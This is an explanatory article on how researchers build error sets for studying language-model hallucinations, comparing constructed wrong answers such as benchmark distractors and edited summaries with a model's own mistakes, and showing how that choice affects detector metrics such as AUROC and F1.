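# Constructed wrong answers and a model's own mistakes: how the choice of error set shapes what studies of model errors find

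## What is an error set, and how is one made?

An error set is a collection of answers, each labeled right or wrong, that researchers use to study the mistakes of language models. A language model can write text that is fluent but false, which most of the literature calls a hallucination. The term also covers statements that go beyond the documents the model was given, and error sets contain both kinds.

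Many researchers use an error set to train a detector, which is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trained models on about 90,000 examples to find, classify and correct errors. Others use one to test detectors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran 22 detection methods on six error sets. An error set can also show how models fail, with no detector involved. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often six models contradicted their source documents or added information not found in them.

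A constructed error is a wrong answer that an exam writer, an editor or another program supplied, rather than one the studied model produced in doing the task. An own-output error is a wrong answer that the studied model produced when given the task. The distinction is easy to miss because the two kinds of error can consist of exactly the same words.

### Detectors and their scores

Some detectors use only text. For example, a second language model might compare the answer with a reference and label it right or wrong. Others use the internal activations of the model that answered, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. It might take the activations at the last token of "Pacific Ocean" and return 0.8, meaning "probably wrong".

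Researchers use forced decoding to get activations for an answer that the model never gave. They feed the model a text it did not write, token by token, and record its activations or the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. For example, they might run "The Java Trench is part of the Pacific Ocean" through a model and record the activations at the final word. Nearly every probe study of constructed errors depends on this method.

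Suppose an error set holds 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Its base rate, the share of answers that are wrong, is 20%. A detector flags 25 answers, and 15 of those are wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.67 here, and it drops towards zero if either precision or recall does.

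Precision, recall and F1 depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for flagging an answer, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

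A detector's precision and F1 depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. When Niu and colleagues had six models from 2023 answer 989 questions from supplied passages, annotators found errors in 510 of the responses by Llama-2-7B-chat and in only 48 of those by GPT-4. Suppose the detector from the example above catches 75% of wrong answers and falsely flags 12.5% of right ones for both models. Its precision would be about 86% and its F1 about 0.80 on the Llama responses. On the GPT-4 responses, its precision would be 23% and its F1 0.36, so about three flags in four would be false alarms. Its AUROC would be the same for both. This stability is one reason Hussain and Kantarcioglu made AUROC their main measure across error sets, two of which were far from evenly split between right and wrong. But a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms in use.

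### One question, five routes

The question "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?" has the answer "Indian". It comes from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked it of Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small open model, in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. A researcher can get a wrong answer to it in several ways.

The easiest wrong answer to obtain is a distractor, a wrong option supplied with a benchmark question. For example, a multiple-choice question about oceans might offer the Arctic, Atlantic, Indian and Pacific. Three of the four are distractors, and they need no further labeling because whoever wrote the question marked the right option.

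An editor can instead start from a true sentence, "The Java Trench lies in the Indian Ocean", and change one word to get "The Java Trench lies in the Pacific Ocean". *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) automated this kind of edit to build the dataset HADES. The program hid words and names in Wikipedia passages and filled the gaps with substitutes from the ten most likely candidates given by BERT, a model that predicts missing text, excluding the original token. It made 20 edited versions of each passage and, to weed out clumsy ones, kept the version that was most predictable to GPT-2, an early language model.

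Later teams had larger models do the editing. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct text, the definition of one type of error and three worked examples, and asked it to add that type of error to the text. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert six types of error, one type after another, to make about 35,000 training passages.

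A model can write a falsehood on request without starting from a true passage. One such prompt gives Mistral the question, the correct answer and then the heading "Incorrect Answer:", which the model might continue with "Pacific Ocean". HaluEval, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2023, contains hallucinated answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. A falsehood written this way is a constructed error rather than the model's own mistake, even if the same model is the one under study, because the model did what the prompt asked.

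The remaining routes let the model try to answer. Mistral answered "Indian Ocean" when three solved examples preceded the question, but "Pacific Ocean" when given a single example and an instruction to be truthful and exact. The second answer is an own-output error. It is also an induced error, meaning one obtained under conditions arranged to make mistakes more likely, although a request for accuracy is a very mild condition of that kind.

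Other studies induced errors in different ways. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, wrote questions from Wikipedia passages and then withheld the passages. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, found that ChatGPT rarely erred on common questions, and chose the subjects of their prompts to draw out more mistakes.

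The simplest way to make an error set is to ask a model questions with ordinary prompts and keep its wrong answers. This yields nothing for Mistral on the Java Trench question, because Mistral answered the ordinary prompt correctly. The researcher has to try other questions until the model gets one wrong.

"Pacific Ocean" can enter an error set by any of these routes, and it will be labeled "wrong" in every case. The routes differ in how the answer was chosen and in what the model was doing when the researcher recorded its activations. The wording may differ too, and with it the risk of a surface cue, which is a feature such as length or style that separates right from wrong answers in an error set but has no bearing on truth. For example, if the wrong answers in a set always read "Pacific Ocean" and the right answers read just "Indian", a detector that only counted words would reach an AUROC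 of 1.

### Who wrote the answer, and who judged it

Making an error set involves choosing who or what writes the wrong answers and who or what decides that they are wrong. People often sort error sets into "automatic" and "manual", which doesn't show which of the two choices the label describes. A program can write errors that people then check, and people can also judge text from a model that wasn't asked to make errors. In their survey of datasets, Rykov and colleagues list how the answers were produced and how they were labeled in separate columns. Either step can be automatic or manual, and published datasets cover all four combinations.

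| | People decided it is wrong | A model decided it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructed error** | HADES, by Liu and colleagues: BERT edits Wikipedia text; four to six judges rule on each edit | HAD training set, by Xu and colleagues: GPT-4o inserts errors; GPT-4o checks them |
| **Own-output error** | RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues: six models respond; two annotators mark each response | PsiloQA, by Rykov and colleagues: 24 models answer; GPT-4o marks the wrong words |

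Constructed errors still need to be judged, because an edit meant to make a text wrong can leave it accurate. In HADES, BERT sometimes put in another true word, or one that meant much the same, as when "working in" became "employed by". Only around 90% of the edits counted as hallucinations in the early rounds of annotation. The judges reached a consensus on 10,954 of the 12,719 edits they were given, and those entered the dataset.

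Liu and colleagues first ran a pilot in which people marked errors in text that GPT-3 had written, but the annotators had trouble agreeing without an original to compare it with. They switched to edited text because it was easier to judge, a reason unrelated to whether its errors resemble those that models make.

For the HAD training set, GPT-4o both inserted the errors and checked them. It judged 82.3% of its own insertions fit for use. Two of the authors then checked each item in a sample of 1,240 and accepted only 66.37%. Not all of the rejected texts were free of errors, because the checkers also rejected items whose error was of a different type from the one intended. Even so, a writer's intention to insert an error, or the same model's approval of its own work, is a weak guarantee that the label is correct.

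RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. Its 17,790 responses carry judged labels, which people assigned after reading each answer. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained an error in 91.8% of cases, and on which words were wrong in 78.8%. A third review followed where they differed considerably. The labels also depend on what counts as an error. RAGTruth counts a statement as a hallucination if the documents do not support it, even if it might be true, and tags the possibly true ones separately. A researcher studying false statements would need to remove those.

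For PsiloQA, GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other models answered without the passages, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and the passage. A filter then removed refusals and questions with no factual answer.

A label can also come from a rule. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected string. This rule needs no judge and works for one-word answers, such as the name of an ocean.

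### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, October 2026), a meta-study, divides benchmarks into three classes by what it calls provenance, the way errors enter a benchmark. Natural benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, collect the outputs that models produce under the intended task and look for errors afterwards. Semi-natural benchmarks keep genuine model errors but arrange or select the conditions so that more of them occur. PsiloQA belongs to this class because of the withheld passages, and so does HaluEval-Wild, which selects real user queries likely to cause trouble. Synthetic benchmarks, such as HADES and HaluEval, create the errors or misleading evidence directly.

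These classes correspond fairly well to own-output errors under ordinary conditions, induced errors and constructed errors, with one exception. Belikova and Rykov also count the FaithEval benchmark as synthetic, which gives models contradictory or counterfactual documents. When a model answers wrongly after reading such a document, it has produced the error itself, so "induced error" is a better label.

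Sorting benchmarks this way takes care, and published classifications can be inconsistent or wrong. Rykov, who worked on both publications, lists PsiloQA as natural in 2025 and as semi-natural in 2026. The 2026 meta-study also mistakenly classifies FavaBench, the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, as a set of injected errors. The injected errors are in the training data for their detector, FAVA. FavaBench contains natural errors, which 20 students marked in responses by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models.

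The more useful part of *Mycelium* is a formula that treats a detector's score as a joint property of the detector and the benchmark. Write *d* for the detector and *B* for the benchmark. Each item drawn from the benchmark's distribution *D* has an input *x*, an answer *y*, some evidence *E* and a true label *ℓ*. Then, with *ℓ′* for the predicted label,

*S*(*d*; *B*) = the average, over items drawn from *D*, of *μ*(*ℓ′*, *ℓ*), where *ℓ′* = Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)).

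The function Π turns the detector's raw output into the kind of label the benchmark uses, and *μ* awards the marks. For the Java Trench, *x* is the question, *y* is "Pacific Ocean", *E* is a reference work and *ℓ* is "wrong". The detector returns 0.7; Π applies a threshold of 0.5 and makes that "wrong"; *μ* compares the two labels and gives 1. The mean over all items is the score. (As written, this suits measures such as accuracy, where each item earns its own mark. AUROC needs an average over pairs of items, and F1 is a ratio of counts, but both depend on *D*, Π and the labels in the same way or, for AUROC, on all of these except the threshold.)

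The formula doesn't measure how good *d* is by itself. How errors enter the set changes *D*, so the same detector can get a different score. The formula doesn't give the size of that difference. The experiment in the meta-study varies the scoring rule, not the source of the errors, so evidence on that has to come from elsewhere.

### Why construct errors at all?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark of injected errors, gives the usual reasons for not collecting a model's natural errors: they are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to annotate. Researchers who inject errors have a record of exactly where each one is, and can make as many as their budget allows.

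Natural errors get scarcer as models improve, so a collected error set can leave out the best models. Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for about ten minutes' work on each response. At that price, and at the error rates Niu and colleagues found in question answering, one annotator would have to read about two responses by Llama-2-7B-chat to find one with an error, at a cost of $7, and about 21 by GPT-4, at a cost of $72. These are rough estimates because the two projects set different tasks. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors on the mathematical models that language models write for optimisation problems, includes a set of natural errors from 13 systems. It leaves out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes on its 484 problems to justify a large annotation study.

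Model judges have made labelling answers much cheaper. Rykov and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA cost $535, less than a cent an answer. By comparison, they roughly estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000, or about 50 cents an answer. For *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, two OpenAI models each labelled 34,100 claims for roughly $50 in all. This removes much of the cost argument for constructed errors, but it doesn't make natural errors less scarce, and the labels may be less accurate. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that relies on automatic annotation, warns users not to assume that such labels are free of error.

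Constructing errors still gives researchers control. They can make equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or produce many examples of a rare kind of error. But constructed errors are less realistic, as people who make them mostly admit. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) grants that "organic" hallucinations are more valuable, but defends synthetic ones because developers seldom have enough organic ones and routinely write artificial test cases for other software. The comparison with software testing is reasonable but limited, since a hand-written test case can show that a detector misses some kind of error, but not how often that kind will occur.

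Whether an error set is suitable, then, depends largely on what it is for. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024) says that its requested errors may differ from unintentional ones, and intends them only for training detectors, not for evaluation. Mishra and colleagues likewise used inserted errors for training and model responses for testing. Each of the six inserted types makes up about 15% of their training errors, but one type, the wrong name, date or other entity, accounts for 48.3% of the errors that annotators found in the models' responses.

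## Are a benchmark's wrong options the mistakes a model would make?

Exam writers supply wrong options, called distractors, so that people who don't know the answer have something to choose. A good distractor matches a common misconception. For example, if an exam asks which ocean the Java Trench is in, someone who vaguely thinks Java is in the Pacific will choose "Pacific", but hardly anyone will choose "Arctic". Teachers can then see from students' choices what they have misunderstood.

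Distractors should also help to separate strong students from weak ones. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, measure this with the discrimination index,

DI = (*U* − *L*) / *N*,

where *U* and *L* are the numbers of students in a high-scoring and a low-scoring group who answer correctly, and *N* is the number of students in each group. If 40 of 50 strong students and 20 of 50 weak students answer correctly, the index is 0.4. A distractor that nobody chooses does nothing to raise it.

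It is hard to predict how many students will choose a distractor just by reading it. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o computer-science questions with two distractors each and asked it which one more students had chosen. At best, GPT-4o was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many benchmark distractors exist because the dataset has one answer per question and the multiple-choice format needs four. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) gave a language model each quiz question with its answer and asked for three plausible distractors. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) first used the answers to other questions in the same benchmark as distractors. For a question about a European country, this produced options that weren't places, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. The paper then used Llama 3.1 70B to write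 more fitting ones.

None of these methods involves putting the question to the model under study and seeing what it gets wrong.

### Two distributions of wrong answers

Suppose a benchmark offers the Arctic, Atlantic and Pacific as wrong answers to the Java Trench question, and a researcher puts all three in an error set. Each makes up a third of the wrong answers to that question. In general, if a question *q* has *k* distractors, the probability that a wrong answer drawn from the benchmark is *w* is

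*P*_bench(*w* | *q*) = 1/*k* if *w* is one of the distractors, and 0 otherwise.

A model's own errors follow a different distribution. Write *P*_M(*w* | *q*) for the probability that the model answers *w* when asked *q*, and *e*(*q*) for the total probability of all its wrong answers. Then, among its errors, the share that are *w* is

*P*_own(*w* | *q*) = *P*_M(*w* | *q*) / *e*(*q*).

Imagine a model that answers the question 100 times and says "Indian" 80 times, "Pacific" 16 times, "Atlantic" twice and "Java Sea" twice. Its error rate *e*(*q*) is 0.2, and the two distributions look like this:

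| Wrong answer | Share of the benchmark's wrong answers | Share of the model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 33.3% | 80% |
| Atlantic | 33.3% | 10% |
| Arctic | 33.3% | 0% |
| Java Sea | 0% | 10% |

A third of a detector's score on the benchmark's wrong answers would come from "Arctic", which this model never outputs, and none of it would come from "Java Sea", which the model sometimes outputs.

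The mix of questions changes as well. Every question in a benchmark contributes the same number of distractors, even if the model never gets it wrong. In a set of the model's own errors, each question contributes in proportion to *e*(*q*), so a question the model misses half the time supplies 50 times as many errors as one it misses 1% of the time. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds its error sets this way, by having each model answer each question and labeling an answer as hallucinated if it makes a definite claim that doesn't match a reference answer. Two models therefore produce different error sets from the same questions.

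Multiple-choice tests also produce errors that are partly constructed and partly the model's own. A model that sees the options and picks "Pacific" has made its own mistake in choosing, but the options limit what that mistake can be. The model can't answer "Java Sea", and it may get the question right by elimination.

### Do models make the mistakes on offer?

A model can pick the right option on a question that it gets wrong when it has to answer without options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same news questions to chatbots with and without options. The chatbots never did worse with options, and usually did much better. The gap averaged 11.0 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini, even though the comparison used whichever of three graders scored the free responses highest. So on at least 11% of questions, on average, Gemini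 3 Pro picked the right option but gave a free response that the grader marked wrong, and an error set made from its wrong choices would miss all of these mistakes.

Perhaps distractors would be closer to models' mistakes if models wrote them. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write new distractors for about 2,000 exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. The models often wrote the same distractors as each other, but generally not the ones people had written. The comparison counted only identical wording, so it would have missed synonyms.

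This compares two kinds of constructed error, not mistakes the models made when answering. Each model was given the right answer and asked for "good distractors", which is a different task from answering the question. Models could write similar distractors and still make quite different mistakes when answering.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong options models choose on a benchmark about short videos of young children with the people around them. In 896 questions about how someone responded to an action, a human annotator wrote one of the three wrong options and Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images as well as text, wrote the other two. Seventeen models made 7,645 errors on these questions. The human-written option drew 22.1% of the errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if models had chosen among the wrong options at random.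 Each model-written option drew about 39.0% on average. The human-written option's share was similar for Qwen models (21.0%) and other models (22.9%).

So the model-written options misled models more often, at least for this type of question. But the models might not have described the videos in those words if they hadn't been shown the options. They may have chosen these options because they resembled the right answer, which the generator had seen, and Huynh and colleagues did not establish that every generated option was wrong. The text alone also provided clues to the right answer, since models that didn't see the videos got between 28.5% and 52.4% of the public questions of this type right, when guessing would give 25%.

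However, some evidence suggests that distractors aimed at people mislead models too. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers. LLaMA and Qwen models of the time, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, tended to choose the same wrong options that students chose most often. This makes sense if the models learned the misconceptions from text that people wrote. This finding is the best reason to think that a carefully written distractor can stand in for a model's error, although these models, too, could only choose from the options given.

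*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, used a judge to compare each model's freely written answers with the distractors for 346 questions. It also checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a distractor than to the true answer. This happened about two-thirds of the time for the distractors that human question designers had marked in advance as the strongest, most of which language models had written. But the judge decided which text was better, and two equally bad texts can contain different mistakes.

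These results don't show how often a model's free-form mistakes match a benchmark's wrong options. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking the questions without options and counting how many of the model's wrong answers match one. Until they do this for a given benchmark, the safest assumption is that its wrong options include only some of the mistakes a model would make, and don't reflect how often it would make each one.

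### TruthfulQA

People wrote the wrong answers in *TruthfulQA* for one purpose and then used them for another. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They were interested in "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because it learned them from human text. They tested many of the draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly.

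*TruthfulQA* tested GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and a model based on T5, all of which are now very old. The best of them was truthful on 58% of questions, compared to 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The paper offers two explanations for why larger models did worse. They may be better at learning human falsehoods, or the questions may exploit weaknesses of those particular models that are unrelated to imitation. If the second explanation is even partly right, the questions are tuned to the failings of models available in 2021, and there is no strong reason to expect a current model to fail on the same ones.

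GPT-3 influenced which questions entered the benchmark, but people wrote the false answers, to serve as references for judging whatever a model said. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many reference answers are paraphrases of each other, so that a judge could match them to different wordings of the same answer. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 as a judge, and its verdicts matched people's 90–96% of the time on models it hadn't seen in training. Used this way, TruthfulQA produces own-output errors with judged labels. Deng and colleagues still use it this way.

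The reference answers are also convenient as an error set because each one already has a label. A researcher can attach each answer to its question, run the text through a model by forced decoding, and train a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. This is quick and takes little compute, but the model never answers the questions itself, so every error in the set is constructed.

The paraphrases caused problems in the original multiple-choice version, which has one correct option and four or five wrong ones. Lin and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each answer separately. Other people later showed models all the options at once. As *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* points out, a model can then do much better than chance by avoiding options that have the same meaning, since only one option can be correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming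 TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. A working version got about two-thirds of the answers right, compared with roughly one in five for guessing. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question.

With only two options, neither can be the odd one out, but true and false answers still tend to sound different. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation, compared to 6% of the false ones. This is probably because the benchmark's questions invite misconceptions, and the true answer to a question like "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" often begins with "No".

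The audit used six surface cues: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long its tokens are on average and how varied its vocabulary is. A simple classifier given only these six numbers, and not the question, reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. If a probe scored 0.75 on the same answers, it would be hard to distinguish from a slightly better detector of negation and hedging.

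Classifiers trained on these answers learn the cues. The researchers tested this on 131 new questions with the style reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, hedging or extra length and the true answer was a bare assertion. One language model generated the questions, a second checked them, and the researchers verified them by hand. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It improved to 45.0% when trained on 476 question pairs selected to weaken the cues. Five of nine types of classifier improved significantly, but two of those five still scored below 50%, so they may have relied on other misleading cues or lacked the information needed to answer.

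Distractors written by models have their own surface cues, which depend on the model that wrote them. Zotos and colleagues estimated how prevalent each option is in Wikipedia and always chose the most prevalent one, ignoring the question. They tried this on general science questions with four options, changing the distractors but keeping the questions and right answers the same. It picked the right answer 34.0% of the time with the original distractors and 39.0% with distractors from the largest Qwen model, but only 19.4% with distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A detector that treated obscure terms as a sign of error would therefore look useful on the Qwen distractors but harmful on those from GPT-OSS-120B.

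### What does a detector measure when the model didn't write the answer?

Even without surface cues like these, distractors can give a misleading picture of a detector, in ways that depend on how the detector works.

The simplest detectors use token probabilities. For an answer with *n* tokens *a*₁ … *a*ₙ, they compute

*s*(*a*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

and treat a high value as a sign of error. (Perplexity, a common measure, is the exponential of *s*.) When a model writes its own answer, it mostly picks likely tokens, so a high *s* suggests that it had no clear favorite. When the answer comes from somewhere else, unfamiliar wording raises *s* too. Suppose a model would normally answer the Java Trench question with the single word "Indian". If a researcher feeds it "That would be the Indian Ocean", the first token might have a probability of only 0.01, although the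 answer is true. Length matters as well. If a detector adds up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, long answers look worse, which is why *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* divides by length when it compares options.

Distractors can also make these detectors look better than they are. The imaginary model above never answers "Arctic", so it presumably gives "Arctic" a very low probability, and a detector will flag it easily. The model gives a fairly high probability to the errors it does make, and these are harder to catch. Strong distractors can instead make detectors look worse than they are. In *Chronologic*, the strongest distractors were more probable than the true answer about two-thirds of the time, so a detector that flagged the less probable of the two texts would have been wrong just as often.

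Other detectors measure agreement between samples. To compute semantic entropy, for example, a researcher asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

*H*(*q*) = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c.

It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread out over more groups.

This formula doesn't include the answer being tested, so "Indian" and "Arctic", as answers to the same question, get the same score. If an error set has one right and one wrong answer for each question, semantic entropy will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however well it works on answers that the model wrote. Deng and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.70 for semantic entropy on answers that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, respectively, wrote to TruthfulQA questions. Anyone who tested it on the benchmark's true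 and false answers instead would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

Some methods avoid this problem by counting how many samples agree with the given answer. They can tell "Indian" from "Arctic", but the test is again too easy. In the example, none of the 100 samples agree with "Arctic", while 16 agree with "Pacific", the model's most likely error.

Probes use the model's activations. Forced decoding doesn't distort these by itself. If the prompt and the tokens are the same, a standard language model computes the same activations whether it chose the tokens or a researcher fed them in, apart from rounding errors. What changes is the selection of texts. Many distractors are texts that the model would almost never write, and the activations may well reflect that. A probe trained on them could learn to recognize unlikely answers, or answers phrased like a popular misconception, instead of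 false ones. This clue is much weaker in a set of the model's own answers, because the model wrote the right ones and the wrong ones alike. (Whether some probes find a more general signal of truth is a separate question.)

A researcher also can't reuse a probe trained on another model's errors. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on one model's activations and tested them on another's, using answers that each model had written. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 for all five pairs of models, which is about chance. The models in each pair encode information differently in their activations, so the classifiers would fail even if both models made the same mistakes.

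### If model rankings stay the same, do the wrong options matter?

Distractors have an advantage over a model's own answers. Because the right and wrong options belong to the same question, a detector can't do well just by recognizing hard questions, as it often can when the model supplies the answers. This makes distractors useful for testing whether a detector responds to the answer at all. The result for semantic entropy is fair as a test of this, because the method can't tell two answers to the same question apart.

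One could also argue that the choice of wrong options makes little difference in practice. The best evidence for this is *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025), which replaced every wrong option in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, with new ones written by a Llama 3.3 70B model trained for the task. It tested 21 models on both versions, with either no worked examples in the prompt or five, for a total of 42 configurations.

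The ranking of these configurations hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.99 by Spearman's measure and 0.94 by Kendall's, which means that about 25 of the 861 pairs of configurations swapped order. The largest shift within any group of subjects was seven places, which was within the margin of error. The new distractors were a little harder, lowering accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

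Byun and Choi also compared how uncertain models were about the four options, using the entropy of the probabilities the models assigned to A, B, C and D. They tested three models in four subject areas, and the difference between the old and new distractors was statistically significant in only one of the 12 comparisons. This check is helpful, but a model could be equally uncertain on average while assigning probability to quite different wrong answers.

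The experiment shows that one set of distractors can replace another for ranking models. D-GEN learned to write distractors by training on 99,800 existing multiple-choice questions, so its distractors unsurprisingly behave like existing ones. Neither set came from mistakes that the tested models made in free-form answers, and the experiment can't show that either set resembles those mistakes.

Accuracy rankings are also fairly insensitive to the choice of wrong options, because a model that knows more will usually pick the right option more often whichever distractors surround it. If new distractors lowered every model's accuracy by five points, the ranking would stay the same. A detector's AUROC, however, depends on how it scores each wrong answer compared to the right ones, so it could fall to chance if the detector relied on some quirk of the old distractors.

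A ranking of models can also stay accurate when some options are mislabeled. Human raters scored D-GEN's distractors on other tasks from 1 to 5 for how clearly wrong they were, and the average for commonsense reasoning was only 3.76. One question asked for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The right answer was "She made up an excuse", but the supposedly wrong options included "She got in trouble". An occasional item like this does little harm to a ranking if it lowers all models' scores by about the same amount. In an error set, however, "She got in trouble" would be a correct answer labeled as wrong, and a detector that accepted it would be marked down.

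When the audit of TruthfulQA cut the benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476, the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.915, but the AUROC of the classifier that used only the six surface cues fell from 0.715 to 0.528. The researchers chose which pairs to remove to lower that AUROC, so the scores of other detectors would probably change less. Still, the ranking alone would not have revealed that a detector could score 0.715 without reading the questions.

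## Do edited texts and hallucinations written on request resemble real errors?

Multiple-choice benchmarks come with distractors, but researchers who want errors in summaries or other free text have to make them, either by editing something correct or by asking a language model for a falsehood. These errors can differ in kind from a model's real errors, such as swapped names when the model under study mostly invents events. They can also carry surface cues that let a detector score well without recognizing any errors.

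### Editing a correct summary by rule

The cheapest method needs only some correct texts and a list of edits. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used rules that Kryscinski and colleagues had devised a year earlier. A program takes a summary that a person wrote and changes it. If the summary reports that Apple "has been accused" of misleading customers over "its new iPad 3.0 version", the edits look like this:

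| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | "iPad" becomes "iPhone" |
| Number swap | "3.0" becomes "10" |
| Pronoun swap | "its" becomes "her" |
| Negation | "has been" becomes "has not been" |
| Noise | "has been" becomes "has has been" |

Because the program makes the changes itself, it can mark the exact location of each error without extra work. But it can only make errors by finding and replacing words, such as swapping a name, so it can't easily invent a press conference that the article never mentions. The noise rule makes a sentence clumsy rather than false.

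Goyal and Durrett tested a second kind of constructed error, written by a model. They had a paraphrasing model rewrite correct summaries, took its tenth-best version instead of its best, and labeled any new information as unsupported. They expected low-ranked paraphrases to contain more mistakes, and mistakes more like the ones a summarization model makes.

### What summarization models got wrong

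To compare these errors with real ones, Goyal and Durrett sorted both by hand into four categories. Entity errors involve a wrong name, number or date. Event errors misstate what happened or who did it. Noun-phrase errors attach a wrong description to something. The fourth category covers repetition, grammatical errors and badly garbled text. They also marked each error outside the fourth category as intrinsic if it mixed up information from the article, or extrinsic if it added information that wasn't there. For example, combining a lawyer and a telephone company into "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic entity error, and an invented press conference is an extrinsic event error.

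They examined 100 summaries that BART, then a leading model, wrote of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. XSum summaries are one sentence long. For CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries are longer and closer to the article's wording, they used 50 summaries from ten models. The categories leave some room for judgment. On 50 summaries that both annotated, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. When they had marked the same words, they agreed on the category 84% of the time.

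On XSum, 60% of BART's errors added new content. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic event errors from shortening or merging sentences. One summary had two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. Neither kind of constructed error had a similar mix of error types. The rule-based set contained some intrinsic event errors, but almost all came from swapping pronouns.

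Goyal and Durrett then trained three detectors on each constructed set. One judged the summary as a whole, and the other two judged each grammatical link between words. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong summaries that a detector flags and the share of right ones that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Each range covers the three detectors.

| Dataset | Errors used for training | Score on held-out constructed errors | Score on summaries that people judged |
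|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rule-based edits | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| XSum | Rule-based edits | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| XSum | Low-ranked paraphrases | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

A detector can therefore score above 90% on constructed errors but do barely better than guessing on real ones. The models are very old, so the percentages themselves are mostly of historical interest.

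The summaries used as correct examples may also have contributed to the collapse on XSum. The method treats every human-written summary as correct, but Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that about 75% of XSum's own summaries were noisy or unsupported. A detector trained on these learns to accept the kind of addition that BART often makes. The test summaries came from four older models and from XSum itself, not from BART, so the 60% figure doesn't describe the errors that the detectors missed.

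### Asking a model for hallucinations

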